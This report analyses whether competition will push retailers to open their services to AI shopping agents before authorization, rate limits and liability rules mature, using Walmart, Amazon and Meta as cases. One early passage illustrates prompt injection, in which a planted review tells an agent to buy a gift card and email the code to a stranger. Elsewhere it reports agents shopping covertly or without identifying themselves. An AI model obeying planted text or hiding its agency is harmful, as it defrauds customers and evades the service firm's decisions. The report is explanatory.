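# Market pressure on firms to grant AI agents broad access to their services

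## What it means to give an AI agent access to a service

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person or firm by acting in other software, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight. The traveller tells the agent the destination, date and budget, and the agent does the searching, filtering and comparing across several sites that the traveller would otherwise do by hand. Giving an agent authority to act in the customer's name is called delegation. Several agents that shop this way reached consumers in autumn 2026: Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots in September, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

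Agent providers, such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that make or run AI agents. A service firm is a company, such as a supermarket, airline or bank, whose website, accounts or data an agent would use. Service firms built their sites for people and now have to decide how much access to give agents. Some will open up quickly to win the customers who come through agents. This report is about whether they will do so before the controls and legal rules for such access are ready.

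### One grocery order, three routes

In Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), the transcript of a talk to investors, an executive talks about putting the weekly shop "on autopilot". Suppose a customer tells an agent to reorder the usual milk, sourdough and laundry detergent for tomorrow and spend less than $60.

A browser agent uses a shop's website through its ordinary pages, usually in the customer's own logged-in session. It reads a page, clicks a button and reads the next page. If the customer asks for "the usual", the agent opens the order history, where it can also read everything else the customer has bought. Then it fills the cart and pays with the saved card. Much of this route's appeal to agent providers is that the shop doesn't have to build or agree to anything. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists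 several ways to get this access: the agent may take control of a browser where the customer has already signed in, work through a browser plug-in, or use the customer's cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in.

This is a clumsy way to shop, though. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) relays Walmart's complaints that agents are slow on pages meant for people, make errors and get stuck. On this route, a firm's activity log, which records who did what and when, also lists the customer's purchases and the agent's together, with nothing to tell them apart.

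A more serious problem is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions. The agent reads whatever the page contains, including text that strangers wrote, so a stranger could use a product review to instruct any AI reader to add a gift card to the cart and email the code to a certain address. A person would ignore the instruction, but an agent might follow it, and inside a logged-in session it can do anything the customer can.

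An agent can also place the same order through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to read data from another or make it act. The agent's software sends a structured request (search for sourdough, add item to cart) and gets a structured reply, so it doesn't have to find buttons on a page. Many firms now offer such functions to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced this kind of access, called the Agent Gateway. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the gateway runs on MCP.

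A shop that offers an API needs a way to confirm that the customer has agreed to the agent's access. The common standard is OAuth. In outline, the agent's app sends the customer to the shop's own sign-in page, where the customer signs in and consents to a stated list of actions. The shop then issues the app an access token, a digital key that lets a program act on the account without the customer's password. The list of permitted actions is the token's scope. If the scope covers reading the cart but not placing orders, the agent cannot place an order, even if a planted review contains instructions to do so. Prompt injection can still happen, because APIs also deliver product descriptions, which can contain planted instructions, but a narrow scope limits what a deceived agent can do.

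Walmart's sign-up is broadly similar. The customer starts in the agent's app, then signs in to Walmart to link a new Agent Profile, a separate identity for that agent inside the customer's account. Walmart also handles requests for "the usual" differently from the browser route. Sunil says Walmart will help the agent find the customer's regular bread or milk without sharing the wider shopping history.

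Programs that call an API normally identify themselves as well. According to its guide for the software that marketplace sellers use, Walmart requires an ID and a secret for each application before it issues access tokens. Once a firm knows which program is calling, it can set a rate limit, which caps how many requests that program may make in a given time. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. That figure is hearsay and therefore weak evidence, but much smaller loads have led to litigation. In 2000, eBay won a court order against an auction aggregator whose crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic.

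The third route is a checkout protocol, one kind of agent protocol (a shared standard for how agents find, call and pay services). It still consists of API calls, but many shops and agent providers agree on the same calls, so nobody has to write a new connection for each shop. Payment also follows a fixed procedure. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes one such standard, which the payments company created with OpenAI and Meta.

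Groceries were an early use. OpenAI (2025) announced on 8 December 2025 that ChatGPT users could fill a cart from the delivery company Instacart and pay for it without leaving the chat. The app took account of past orders and favourite brands, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported, and after payment Instacart assigned a human shopper to pick and deliver the goods. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets out how the money moves:

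- The customer saves a payment method in ChatGPT.
- At checkout the payment details go straight to the shop's payment processor, with limits attached.
- The processor returns a token that works for this one payment.
- OpenAI forwards the token to the shop, which uses it to complete the sale.

The shop stays the "merchant of record", meaning the seller that takes the payment. The agent provider is a messenger.

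OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the feature behind the Instacart purchases, in March 2026, after only about a dozen merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify had gone live with it, according to the payments company Eco. The protocol continued, with a new stable version in April. Google developed a rival, the Universal Commerce Protocol, with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy and Target. Items that a customer picks in the chat can be added to an existing Walmart cart, according to RetailWire.

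### How broad is the access?

All three routes can end with the same milk on the same doorstep. They differ a great deal in how much else the agent could have done along the way. Five questions capture most of that:

1. Can the agent only read, or can it also write, meaning change something? Checking a price is reading. Placing an order or editing a delivery address is writing.
2. How many functions does the access cover?
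3. For how long does the permission last: one payment, one session, or until somebody cancels it?
4. Which agents does the firm admit?
5. When must a person approve what the agent is about to do?

An agent has broad access when it can write as well as read, across many functions, for a long time, with few human checks. The fourth question is how widely a firm grants that access, which can vary independently of the others.

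Walmart's gateway gives agents an intermediate level of access. They have write access, since they can buy, but only a few functions are available. Huxiu's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), a Chinese business article, lists searching, filling a cart, ordering and tracking delivery. Walmart's rules forbid an agent to change the payment method, and KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* adds that agents get no access to card data. The permission lasts until the customer turns it off. The gateway is an invitation-only beta for now, and Walmart threatens to block agents that break its terms.

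By default, the customer confirms every purchase. The customer can instead let the agent buy within a spending limit; Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200. Rijo noticed that Walmart doesn't say what period the limit covers, so it could apply to a single order, a day's shopping or a whole month's. The period matters because a $50 limit per order would not cap a month's spending unless the number of orders was also limited, whereas a $50 monthly limit would barely cover a household's food for a week.

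Amazon, by contrast, officially gives outside agents no access without its permission, so its answer to the fourth question makes the other four nearly irrelevant. Amazon reserves the right in its terms to bar or limit agents at its discretion, as the research firm EMARKETER notes. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, saying that Meta had no permission and that the agent did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon meanwhile promotes its own shopping tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me.

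A browser agent that gets past a retailer's block has access to the customer's full account. For as long as the session lasts, it can read the order history, make purchases, and change the address or card wherever the customer could. It stops for approval only if its maker designed it to. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this kind of access, accusing Perplexity of using its Comet browser to make purchases covertly. A ban therefore tends to leave an agent with either no access or almost full access.

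The five scales also vary independently, so calling a firm "open" is imprecise. Any agent can call a checkout that supports the Agentic Commerce Protocol, according to the protocol's site, but the agent gets little else. Walmart's interface for marketplace sellers is closer to the reverse. According to Walmart's *Marketplace Partners* page, software that a seller has authorized can control listings, stock, orders and prices, which is a large part of running a shop.

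### Who decides what

The customer chooses whether to use an agent and which one, and can usually withdraw the permission later. If the service firm offers settings, the customer also picks the spending limit and the level of approval. But customers can choose only from the options others have designed, so they can't set up an agent profile at a shop that doesn't offer them.

The agent provider controls how the agent behaves between the customer's instructions, such as which shops it tries, whether it identifies itself as an agent, and when it stops to ask the customer. For example, Anthropic designed Claude Duet to get the user's approval for online purchases, even at shops that don't require it.

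A firm that opens its service to AI agents decides which agents to admit, which interface they use, and what information they receive. Home Depot's chief information officer says the retailer will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for, and PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that it is discussing with Meta how Muse should do so. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) argues that technical progress makes agents' dealings "unscripted", so that software can communicate with a business it has not dealt with before. Whether those dealings are also "unrestricted" depends on market structure and governance, however capable the agent is.

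These powers overlap, and the boundaries between them are still in dispute. One open question is whether a customer's permission can admit an agent that the firm has refused. Pattison and colleagues read the early ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity as a step towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform. They think the law should instead strongly presume that someone entitled to use a service may send an agent to do it.

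### Two speeds

The concern about market pressure is that firms may open their services to AI agents faster than three safeguards mature. A firm moves along one of the five scales of openness when it lets agents write where they could only read, adds functions, extends permissions, admits more agents or drops approvals.

The first of these safeguards is authorization, which establishes which agent is acting, for whom, and within what scope. OAuth already handles much of this for ordinary apps. Pattison and colleagues point to extensions of it that would give a firm an auditable link between an agent and the person behind it. Changing such systems takes time even when one company controls both ends. On 30 July 2026, Walmart stopped issuing an older kind of shared key to its sellers' software providers in favour of OAuth, which Walmart's *Delegated access authorization* page calls more secure.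 Existing keys work until the end of April 2027, nine months later, according to its partner page.

Rate limits are technically the easiest of the three, but choosing the right limit is hard. A limit designed for human shoppers may slow or block a legitimate agent that compares forty kinds of detergent, while a generous limit may let a faulty agent place orders all night.

Liability rules determine who bears the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing, and a firm cannot set these rules alone. Huxiu points out that a bank may treat a mistaken purchase as one the customer authorized. Spending limits and approvals make losses smaller or rarer, but they do not determine who bears them.

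If competition pushes firms along the five scales while scopes are still crude, rate limits are still guesswork and no one has settled who bears the losses, then access will have expanded faster than the safeguards. Firms might instead open slowly, or only as far as their controls reach. Walmart's timetable could support either reading. It announced the gateway and the profiles together on 21 October, but the gateway was already in beta, while the profiles, which hold the spending limits, were up to a month away. However, Walmart had let in only invited agents.

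Browser agents already have broad access to many services whose owners never chose to give it, so a firm that builds a gateway may be narrowing what agents can do. That depends on whether agents switch from the browser to the gateway or keep using both.

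## The view that competition will open services before safeguards are ready

An AI agent buying laundry detergent can compare five shops in the time a person takes to open one website. If it can place orders at only four of them, the fifth will probably lose the sale, even if its detergent is the cheapest. Some people expect safeguards to lag because they think firms will respond to such losses by rushing to give agents access. They also argue that customers won't be able to tell a safe interface from an unsafe one, and that when an unsafe one fails, people outside the firm will suffer most of the damage.

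### What a closed service loses

Customers often stay with a business because switching takes effort. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a new tax preparer but doesn't want to explain her finances all over again. An agent that already had her financial details could give them to any number of preparers with almost no effort on her part. A firm that was slow to open its services to agents could then rely less on its customers' inertia, and a firm that agents couldn't use might never be considered.

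In the trade press, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) warns retailers that they must choose how much of their stock, pricing and product data to open to agents, with "laggards losing visibility entirely". This is a forecast, and retailers need to grant only read access to stay visible. A shop could publish its prices to every agent and let none of them place an order. Competition pushes retailers to grant broad access only if agents favour shops where they can also buy.

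The argument for releasing software quickly and securing it later predates AI agents. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that a program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and its users find it hard to switch, so the first company to enter a market may keep it. It is therefore rational, he wrote, to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The company also has to attract outside developers, whose applications make its platform valuable. Compulsory security makes their work harder, so the company leaves it out or makes it easy to bypass.

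Agent providers are now in a position similar to the developers'. A shop that requires a separate profile, a narrow scope and approval for every order takes more work to support than one that issues a single token for everything.

One weakness in the comparison is that Anderson's early winner keeps its customers because switching is hard, while Rothschild and colleagues expect agents to make it easy. A shop that opened six months late would then lose six months of agent sales but could win the customers back afterwards. The early shop's lead would last only if customers had already linked their accounts and set their spending limits there, and didn't want to repeat the setup elsewhere.

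### What customers cannot see

Anderson borrows an explanation from the economist George Akerlof for why good security may not sell. In the example, a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000.

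Interfaces for agents could have the same problem. One shop may spend a year limiting agents' permissions and setting up fraud monitoring, while another copies a template over a weekend. Customers get the same milk from both and can't see the difference in safeguards, so the careful shop can't charge extra for its work.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made this complaint about technology in general at a conference in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO* reports Whitehouse as saying that companies know how to build secure products but the market gives them no incentive to do it.

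A year later Patrick Opet, the security chief of the bank JPMorganChase, applied the complaint to services that connect to one another. His *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025) blames "fierce competition" for software companies' habit of putting new features ahead of security. The letter gives the example of an AI calendar service with read-only access to a company's email. The service saves time when it works properly, but anyone who breaks into it can read the company's confidential messages. Opet singles out connections that rely on OAuth and expects AI agents to increase the risk.

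Opet was writing from experience, since several of the bank's suppliers had suffered security incidents over the previous three years and the bank had to isolate some of them. But these suppliers sold business software. A shop that admits a customer's agent is in a somewhat different position, because the customer has far less power to inspect the shop than the bank has to inspect its suppliers.

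### Losses that fall on other people

A firm may know that its interface is weak and still not fix it if other people bear the losses. Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Four countries are a small sample, but this is the pattern one would expect if banks guard most carefully against their own losses.

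Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. *Information Security Economics* recounts that Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram applied the idea to computer security in 2000. On this view, someone who connects an insecure computer to the internet, like someone who burns coal, doesn't pay for all the harm this does to others.

A carelessly designed agent interface could shift losses onto others in much the same way. If thieves stole a shop's access tokens and used them to order gift cards, customers might spend weeks disputing the charges, and their banks might refund some of the money. Contracts can shift even more of the loss. Technology vendors already use their terms of use to leave buyers, users and wider society with the risk, according to *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy*, from the defence think tank RUSI.

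### When a firm opens early

A short inequality combines these points. A firm opens early if

**G > b × p × L**

- G is the extra profit from opening now instead of waiting for better safeguards.
- p is the chance of a serious failure in the meantime.
- L is the total loss that such a failure would cause, to everyone.
- b is the share of that loss that the firm itself bears.

Suppose a shop would gain $4 million (G) by opening early, with a 5% chance (p) of a $200 million loss (L), of which it would bear 25% (b). The total expected loss is $10 million. The shop's share is $2.5 million, so it expects to gain $1.5 million overall and opens. Customers, banks and other outsiders bear the remaining $7.5 million of expected loss. The shop would wait only if b rose above 40%, because its own expected loss would then exceed $4 million.

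The share b also affects how carefully the shop opens. If $3 million of extra security work would cut the chance of failure from 5% to 1%, it would prevent $8 million of expected losses. The work would be worth its cost overall, but the shop would skip it because it would save only $2 million of its own money.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach the same conclusion about AI agents in general. In their model, many firms deploy agents and each decides how much effort to put into checking them. That effort falls towards zero as the share of the social loss that firms bear falls towards zero. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect a "lemons market for agentic labor", in which cheap, unaudited agents crowd out audited ones.

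The hardest number to estimate is p, and a firm with no reliable way to estimate it can easily convince itself that p is low. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain (CISA, 2026). In a passage that the software vendor TinyFish quotes, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and standards mature, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

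Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, presents a fuller model in which a firm chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defence. Choi studies firms where more capable AI comes with more "authority exposure", meaning access to data, reach across systems and the right to act. This is close to broad access, although these firms use AI in their own operations rather than admitting other people's agents.

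In Choi's model, a firm that would itself lose heavily from a breach may deploy less AI as the AI improves, because the added risk outweighs the added output. In Choi's illustrative numbers, a fourfold rise in capability raises a retailer's best level of deployment from 2.15 to 2.62 and lowers a healthcare firm's from 1.50 to 1.00. If the same logic holds for outside agents, supermarkets would give them broader access as they improved, while hospitals would reduce their access.

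Once Choi adds losses to outsiders to the model, however, firms deploy more than is best for society. If a financial firm's breaches cost outsiders as much as they cost the firm, an unregulated firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84. A regulator who could control only deployment would set it at 0.26. Choi scaled these numbers to average breach costs by industry, and they don't measure what any real firm does. The firms in the model also have no competitors. Choi suggests that competition might push a firm to adopt advanced AI even where the firm would be better off without it.

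### Adding a rival

The invented shop, A, now has a rival, B, that faces the same odds, and whichever shop opens alone takes its $4 million from the other. The table shows each shop's expected result compared with both waiting, and the expected loss to everyone else.

| Shop A | Shop B | A's result | B's result | Expected loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Opens | Waits | +$1.5m | −$4m | $7.5m |
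| Waits | Opens | −$4m | +$1.5m | $7.5m |
| Opens | Opens | −$2.5m | −$2.5m | $15m |

A does better by opening, whatever B does. If B waits, A gains $1.5 million instead of nothing, and if B opens, A loses $2.5 million instead of $4 million. B faces the same choice, so both open. Neither takes any business from the other, and each ends up $2.5 million worse off than if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to wait wouldn't last without enforcement, because each shop would profit from breaking it.

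A shop opens below the 40% threshold and waits above it, whether or not it has a rival. But competition removes the profit from opening early, so the shops too would be better off under a rule that made everyone wait.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure among AI developers. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

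One firm's security can also depend more directly on another's choices. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) analyse two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening protects an airline from bags it checks in, but not from bags transferred from the other airline. In their numerical example, screening costs 185 and a bomb would cost 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb itself and a 10% chance of passing one on to the other airline.

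If the other airline screens, screening saves 200 in expected losses and is worth the 185. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, because a bag transferred from the other airline may still destroy the plane. So either both airlines screen or neither does. Unlike the two shops, each airline would screen if it could count on the other to do the same. A trade association might be enough to arrange that, and Kunreuther and Heal suggest that such an association could refuse transfers from airlines that don't screen. If screening cost between 200 and 280, the airlines would be in a prisoner's dilemma like the shops.

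The problem is worse in computer networks, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Kunreuther and Heal show that the benefit of protecting one computer falls towards zero as the number of unprotected computers around it grows.

Agents could link shops in this way, because an agent that picks up a planted instruction on a careless shop's page may carry it into the customer's logged-in session at a careful shop. The careful shop's customers are then already partly exposed, so opening its own service adds less risk. In the invented example, the added expected loss might fall from $2.5 million to $2.2 million once the rival opens. A shop with $2.4 million to gain would therefore wait until its rival opened, then open immediately.

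### Reputation, new sales and trust

The inequality leaves out the customers a breach drives away. With R as the future profit the firm would lose as a result, it opens early only if G > p × (b × L + R). The invented shop would wait only if R exceeded $30 million, which is seven and a half times what it hopes to gain by opening. A national supermarket chain could plausibly lose that much, but a small online shop probably couldn't.

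For reputation to work, though, customers must know whom to blame. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that incentives to invest in safety are weaker when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A wrong order through an agent could be the fault of the shop, the agent provider or a stranger who planted a review, and the customer may be unable to find out which. If every large shop has opened its services to agents, an angry customer also has few careful shops to switch to. Reputation is therefore a strong check on a single spectacular failure that people can trace to one company, but not on frequent small frauds.

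The two-shop example is also too pessimistic because it assumes that every sale comes from the rival. Rothschild and colleagues expect easier communication to give both customers and businesses more options, and some of the resulting purchases wouldn't have happened otherwise. If half of the $4 million is new business, two open shops each end up only $0.5 million worse off than if both had waited. If $3 million is new, each ends up $0.5 million better off, so the shops are no longer in a trap.

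Outsiders still face $15 million of expected losses, but customers gain the convenience of using agents, which the inequality doesn't count. In the $3 million case, the two shops together gain $6 million of new profit, while total expected losses are $20 million, so opening early is worthwhile overall only if customers value the earlier access at more than $14 million. New sales can therefore justify opening early, but the shops would open even if customers valued it less, because the shops don't count the customers' benefit when deciding.

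The objection most relevant to the race is that a firm may win business by being careful. Some companies evidently thought that business customers would choose a product for its security. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* describes the rush that followed OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with minimal guardrails. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy, but Nvidia promoted its own add-on as a way to make OpenClaw more secure. The AI company Perplexity pitched itself as a safer alternative.

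Large business customers can bargain with suppliers as well as choose among them. Opet urges companies to reject risky integrations until suppliers offer something better, and losing a customer the size of JPMorganChase would hurt a supplier. Someone ordering milk has neither a security department nor that bargaining power.

A seal of approval could show which services have adequate safeguards. Kunreuther and Heal argue that passengers would avoid airlines without one, so the seal would bring in business. Anderson's experience with security certificates is less encouraging. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, which gives it a motive to look for the one who asks the fewest questions. For a seal on agent interfaces, someone other than the vendor would need to choose the evaluator. Agent providers could do this,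 since they deal with many shops and could steer customers away from careless ones, but they also want as many shops as possible to connect.

Not all firms have rushed so far. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, published in August 2026, describes the agents that organisations currently offer to outsiders as tightly scoped, with strict guardrails. That caution concerns firms' own agents more than the access they grant to other people's agents. It is also compatible with the race argument, because while few customers arrive through agents, G is small and firms lose little by waiting. The harder test will come if agents begin to bring in a large share of sales before firms bear more of the losses.

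## The view that firms will keep control of access

The two invented shops had something to gain by opening to agents, but some real firms would lose money by doing so, however good their safeguards were. For example, a marketplace that sells advertising would lose some of its advertising income if agents visited its pages in place of people, because advertisers pay to reach people.

People who expect firms to keep control of access base their view on this difference between business models. They predict that firms under pressure will either shut agents out or admit them on their own terms, and will seldom grant broad access. If they are right, access won't get far ahead of the safeguards, because most firms will restrict it.

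### What an agent costs a marketplace

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its total revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Advertising's share of profit is probably larger, since showing an advert costs far less than delivering a parcel. In *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, Herrera (2026) calls advertising a key source of Amazon's profit and sees Muse as a threat to it, because Muse's users skip the pages where the adverts appear.

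The advertising business also relies on people starting their search at Amazon, as EMARKETER points out in *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. Fewer people may now be doing so. In a February 2026 survey reported in Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026), 71% of American adults online had used Google to look for products in the past month, and 54% had used Amazon. A few years earlier, Amazon had been the more likely starting point.

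An example with invented numbers shows how advertising changes the decision. Suppose a marketplace makes $3 on an average order, plus $4 from the adverts the customer sees while shopping. A hundred of its customers would rather send an agent. If the marketplace admits the agents, it keeps all hundred orders but loses the advertising, which leaves $300. If it refuses, some customers will shop by hand and the rest will go elsewhere. Each customer who stays brings in $7, so refusing pays better until 58 of the hundred leave. A shop without advertising makes $3 on each order either way, so it loses by refusing as soon as one customer leaves.

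In the race argument's inequality, G was the extra profit from opening early. For this marketplace, G is negative until more than half of the customers who want agents are ready to leave. The example leaves out new customers that agents might bring, which would favour opening, and impulse purchases, which would favour refusing.

A fee from the agent provider would give the marketplace more reason to admit agents. If the provider paid $2 an order, admitting agents would bring in $500, and the marketplace would do better to open once 29 customers were ready to leave. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, may have a similar arrangement in mind. At a conference on 17 November 2026, he said that Amazon had never ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they would have to give customers a good experience and both sides would have to get fair value, the Chinese technology site IT Home reported.

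Outside agents don't seem to have cost Amazon much yet. Its advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had forecast, but Jassy told them that outside agents were not the cause. He also said that few customers shop through such agents so far. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports both remarks. Amazon is therefore trying to protect income that it expects outside agents to reduce, and it can offer customers its own agent instead.

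More than 400 million customers used that agent, Alexa for Shopping, in the year to October. According to Jassy, its American users spend 50% more per order than other customers. Heavy spenders may be more likely to try it, so the figure doesn't prove that the assistant makes anyone buy more. Still, the figure helps explain why Amazon wants Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent in its store, even though Jassy expects to work with outside agents eventually.

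### Keeping agents out

Amazon's first blocks relied on robots.txt, a public file that lists the automated visitors a website's owner wants to keep out. Programs can ignore it. In July 2025, Amazon updated the file to exclude Google's agents, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools*. That November, OpenAI introduced a shopping research feature in ChatGPT, and Amazon changed the file again. TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* reports that ChatGPT could no longer read Amazon's product pages, prices or reviews, so Amazon was refusing read access as well as purchases.

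Before blocking Meta's Muse assistant, Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from it entirely, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. TechSpot reports that Meta declined. On 20 September, Muse users who tried to shop at Amazon began to see a pop-up with the words "an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

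Amazon cited transparency, security and privacy as its reasons for blocking Meta's Muse agent. It objected that Muse did not identify itself, that Meta had given no notice of the visits, and that Muse seemed to capture customers' login details, according to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026). An Amazon spokesman said more generally that outside applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

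When Meta launched Muse, it had tried to answer the worry about passwords by saying that the agent runs on a secure virtual machine in Meta's cloud and that the user's login details are stored separately, so the AI model never sees them. TechSpot thinks Amazon's complaint partly contradicts this, but both companies could be right, because Meta's systems can hold a password that the model never reads. Hiding the password from the model protects against planted instructions to reveal it, but the customer has still given an Amazon password to another company, and thieves could steal it from Meta's systems.

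In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said of retailers that hold back, "Obviously, not everyone wants to be an early adopter." He added that Meta would work with firms on terms that made sense for them.

Amazon says it applies the same policy to every outside agent, and other agents have had problems. DoNews' *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese business column, reports that a user of Elon Musk's Grok Bot posted a screenshot of a similar warning on 15 October. Musk advised the user to send the bot to other sites, which might be cheaper. The race argument relies on this kind of competitive pressure, but Amazon kept its block.

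IT Home reported in November that users of OpenAI's Dots have also had difficulty buying from Amazon. This is more surprising, because Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February. Forrester speculated at the time that OpenAI's checkout might become an Amazon buy button. Nine months later, Jassy was still describing talks with each agent company.

eBay has moved in the same direction. Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* reports that eBay, like Amazon, is restricting independent agents from completing purchases, and that both cite security and the customer's experience.

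The evidence on business software is thinner. Fintech.News' *Platforms Clamp Down on Customer AI Agent Access*, a short AI-assisted rewrite of a PYMNTS report, names Slack, Workday and LinkedIn among the platforms that limit what customers' own agents can access. Some platforms reportedly block agents completely, while others withhold certain data or functions. They cite security and privacy law, but some are also steering customers towards their own AI tools.

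If the report is right, competition may put less pressure on business software firms than on retailers to let agents in. A shopper can buy detergent from another shop within a minute, but a company that keeps its staff records in Workday would need months to move them, so it has little leverage if Workday refuses an agent access.

### Letting agents in on the firm's terms

Walmart compares its Agent Profiles, which have spending limits and approvals, to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times. In both cases, the customer names the extra user, sees that user's purchases separately and can remove the user at any time. The comparison also fits the view that firms will keep control, because a card's issuer decides what an authorised user may do, and Walmart wrote the terms for agents.

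Home Depot's demand that agents identify the customer they are buying for would help it spot fraud and let it keep a direct relationship with shoppers who might otherwise become, in effect, Meta's customers. Bishop describes the wider dispute as a fight over who controls that relationship when agents do the buying.

Both retailers were still testing or negotiating their arrangements in late October 2026, so the arrangements are better evidence of what the retailers want than of how well the terms work.

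When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A Walmart executive said in Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* that this handoff keeps the company from being "invisible on the customer's journey". Walmart also sells advertising, though much less than Amazon. By taking over before checkout, it can still recommend products and speak to the customer in its own words.

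Other retailers have set different limits on agents. The shopping channel QVC lets them complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the Coach handbag brand, sells through Google's AI tools but does not let agents use its own checkout. Best Buy has joined Walmart and Shopify as a partner of Muse.

Amazon gives outside AI systems access selectively, where it suits the business. Three days after the Muse block, it announced a plugin that brings sellers' Amazon data into Anthropic's Claude, initially as a beta. Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*, presents it as a way for sellers to use Amazon's data and advice in AI tools they already have. A seller who manages stock through Claude isn't skipping any adverts, and better-stocked sellers bring Amazon more sales. The plugin is Amazon's own product, so Amazon chose what Claude can access.

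### Closed and open agent markets

Together, such deals could create a closed market. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish "agentic walled gardens", in which a platform controls which agents and businesses can deal with each other, from an open "web of agents", in which any customer's agent can deal with any business's agent. The closed version is closer to a phone's app store, while the open one resembles the web, where a new shop needs no agreement with each browser's maker.

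Anyone can adopt a public checkout protocol, but Meta's Muse can get access to large retailers only if each of them welcomes it. A new agent provider with a few thousand users would have much less to offer Walmart or Home Depot than Meta does. If every large retailer negotiates separately, the biggest agent providers could get access that smaller ones can't.

Amazon is meanwhile bringing other shops' products onto its own platform. Its Shop Direct feature shows products that Amazon doesn't sell, and Buy for Me can purchase some of them from the other shop's site. In March 2026, Amazon began supporting feeds that merchants can use to send it their product data. Forrester imagines a future in which most brands feel they must send one. Customers could then buy from nearly any shop, but only by using Amazon's agent.

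Some safeguards are easier in a closed market, where the platform can check who runs each agent, set limits and cut off any that misbehave. But a platform that sells a competing agent can also use those powers against rivals, by setting conditions they can't accept or charging them too much. An open market would give smaller firms a better chance, but it would need shared standards for identity and permission, because no single platform could enforce its own.

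### Security and income as motives

Amazon would have had reason to block Muse whether it cared mainly about security or advertising, so the block doesn't show which matters more to the company. Critics suspect it is advertising. Practical Ecommerce concludes that the fight is "almost certainly about control".

The security reasons are probably more than an excuse. The best evidence is that retailers that want agents' business ask for the same safeguard as firms with opposite commercial interests. Home Depot does not want to turn Muse away, but it also wants the agent to identify itself. Walmart built separate profiles to tell an agent's purchases from the customer's. Fashion retailers worry about security, fraud and reliability as well as lost advertising, according to the trade publication Glossy.

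Amazon's other conduct fits the income explanation better. When it stopped ChatGPT from reading product pages, the risk to customers' accounts was small, since anyone can read those pages without a password. Amazon may also have wanted to reduce the load on its servers or keep its reviews from competitors.

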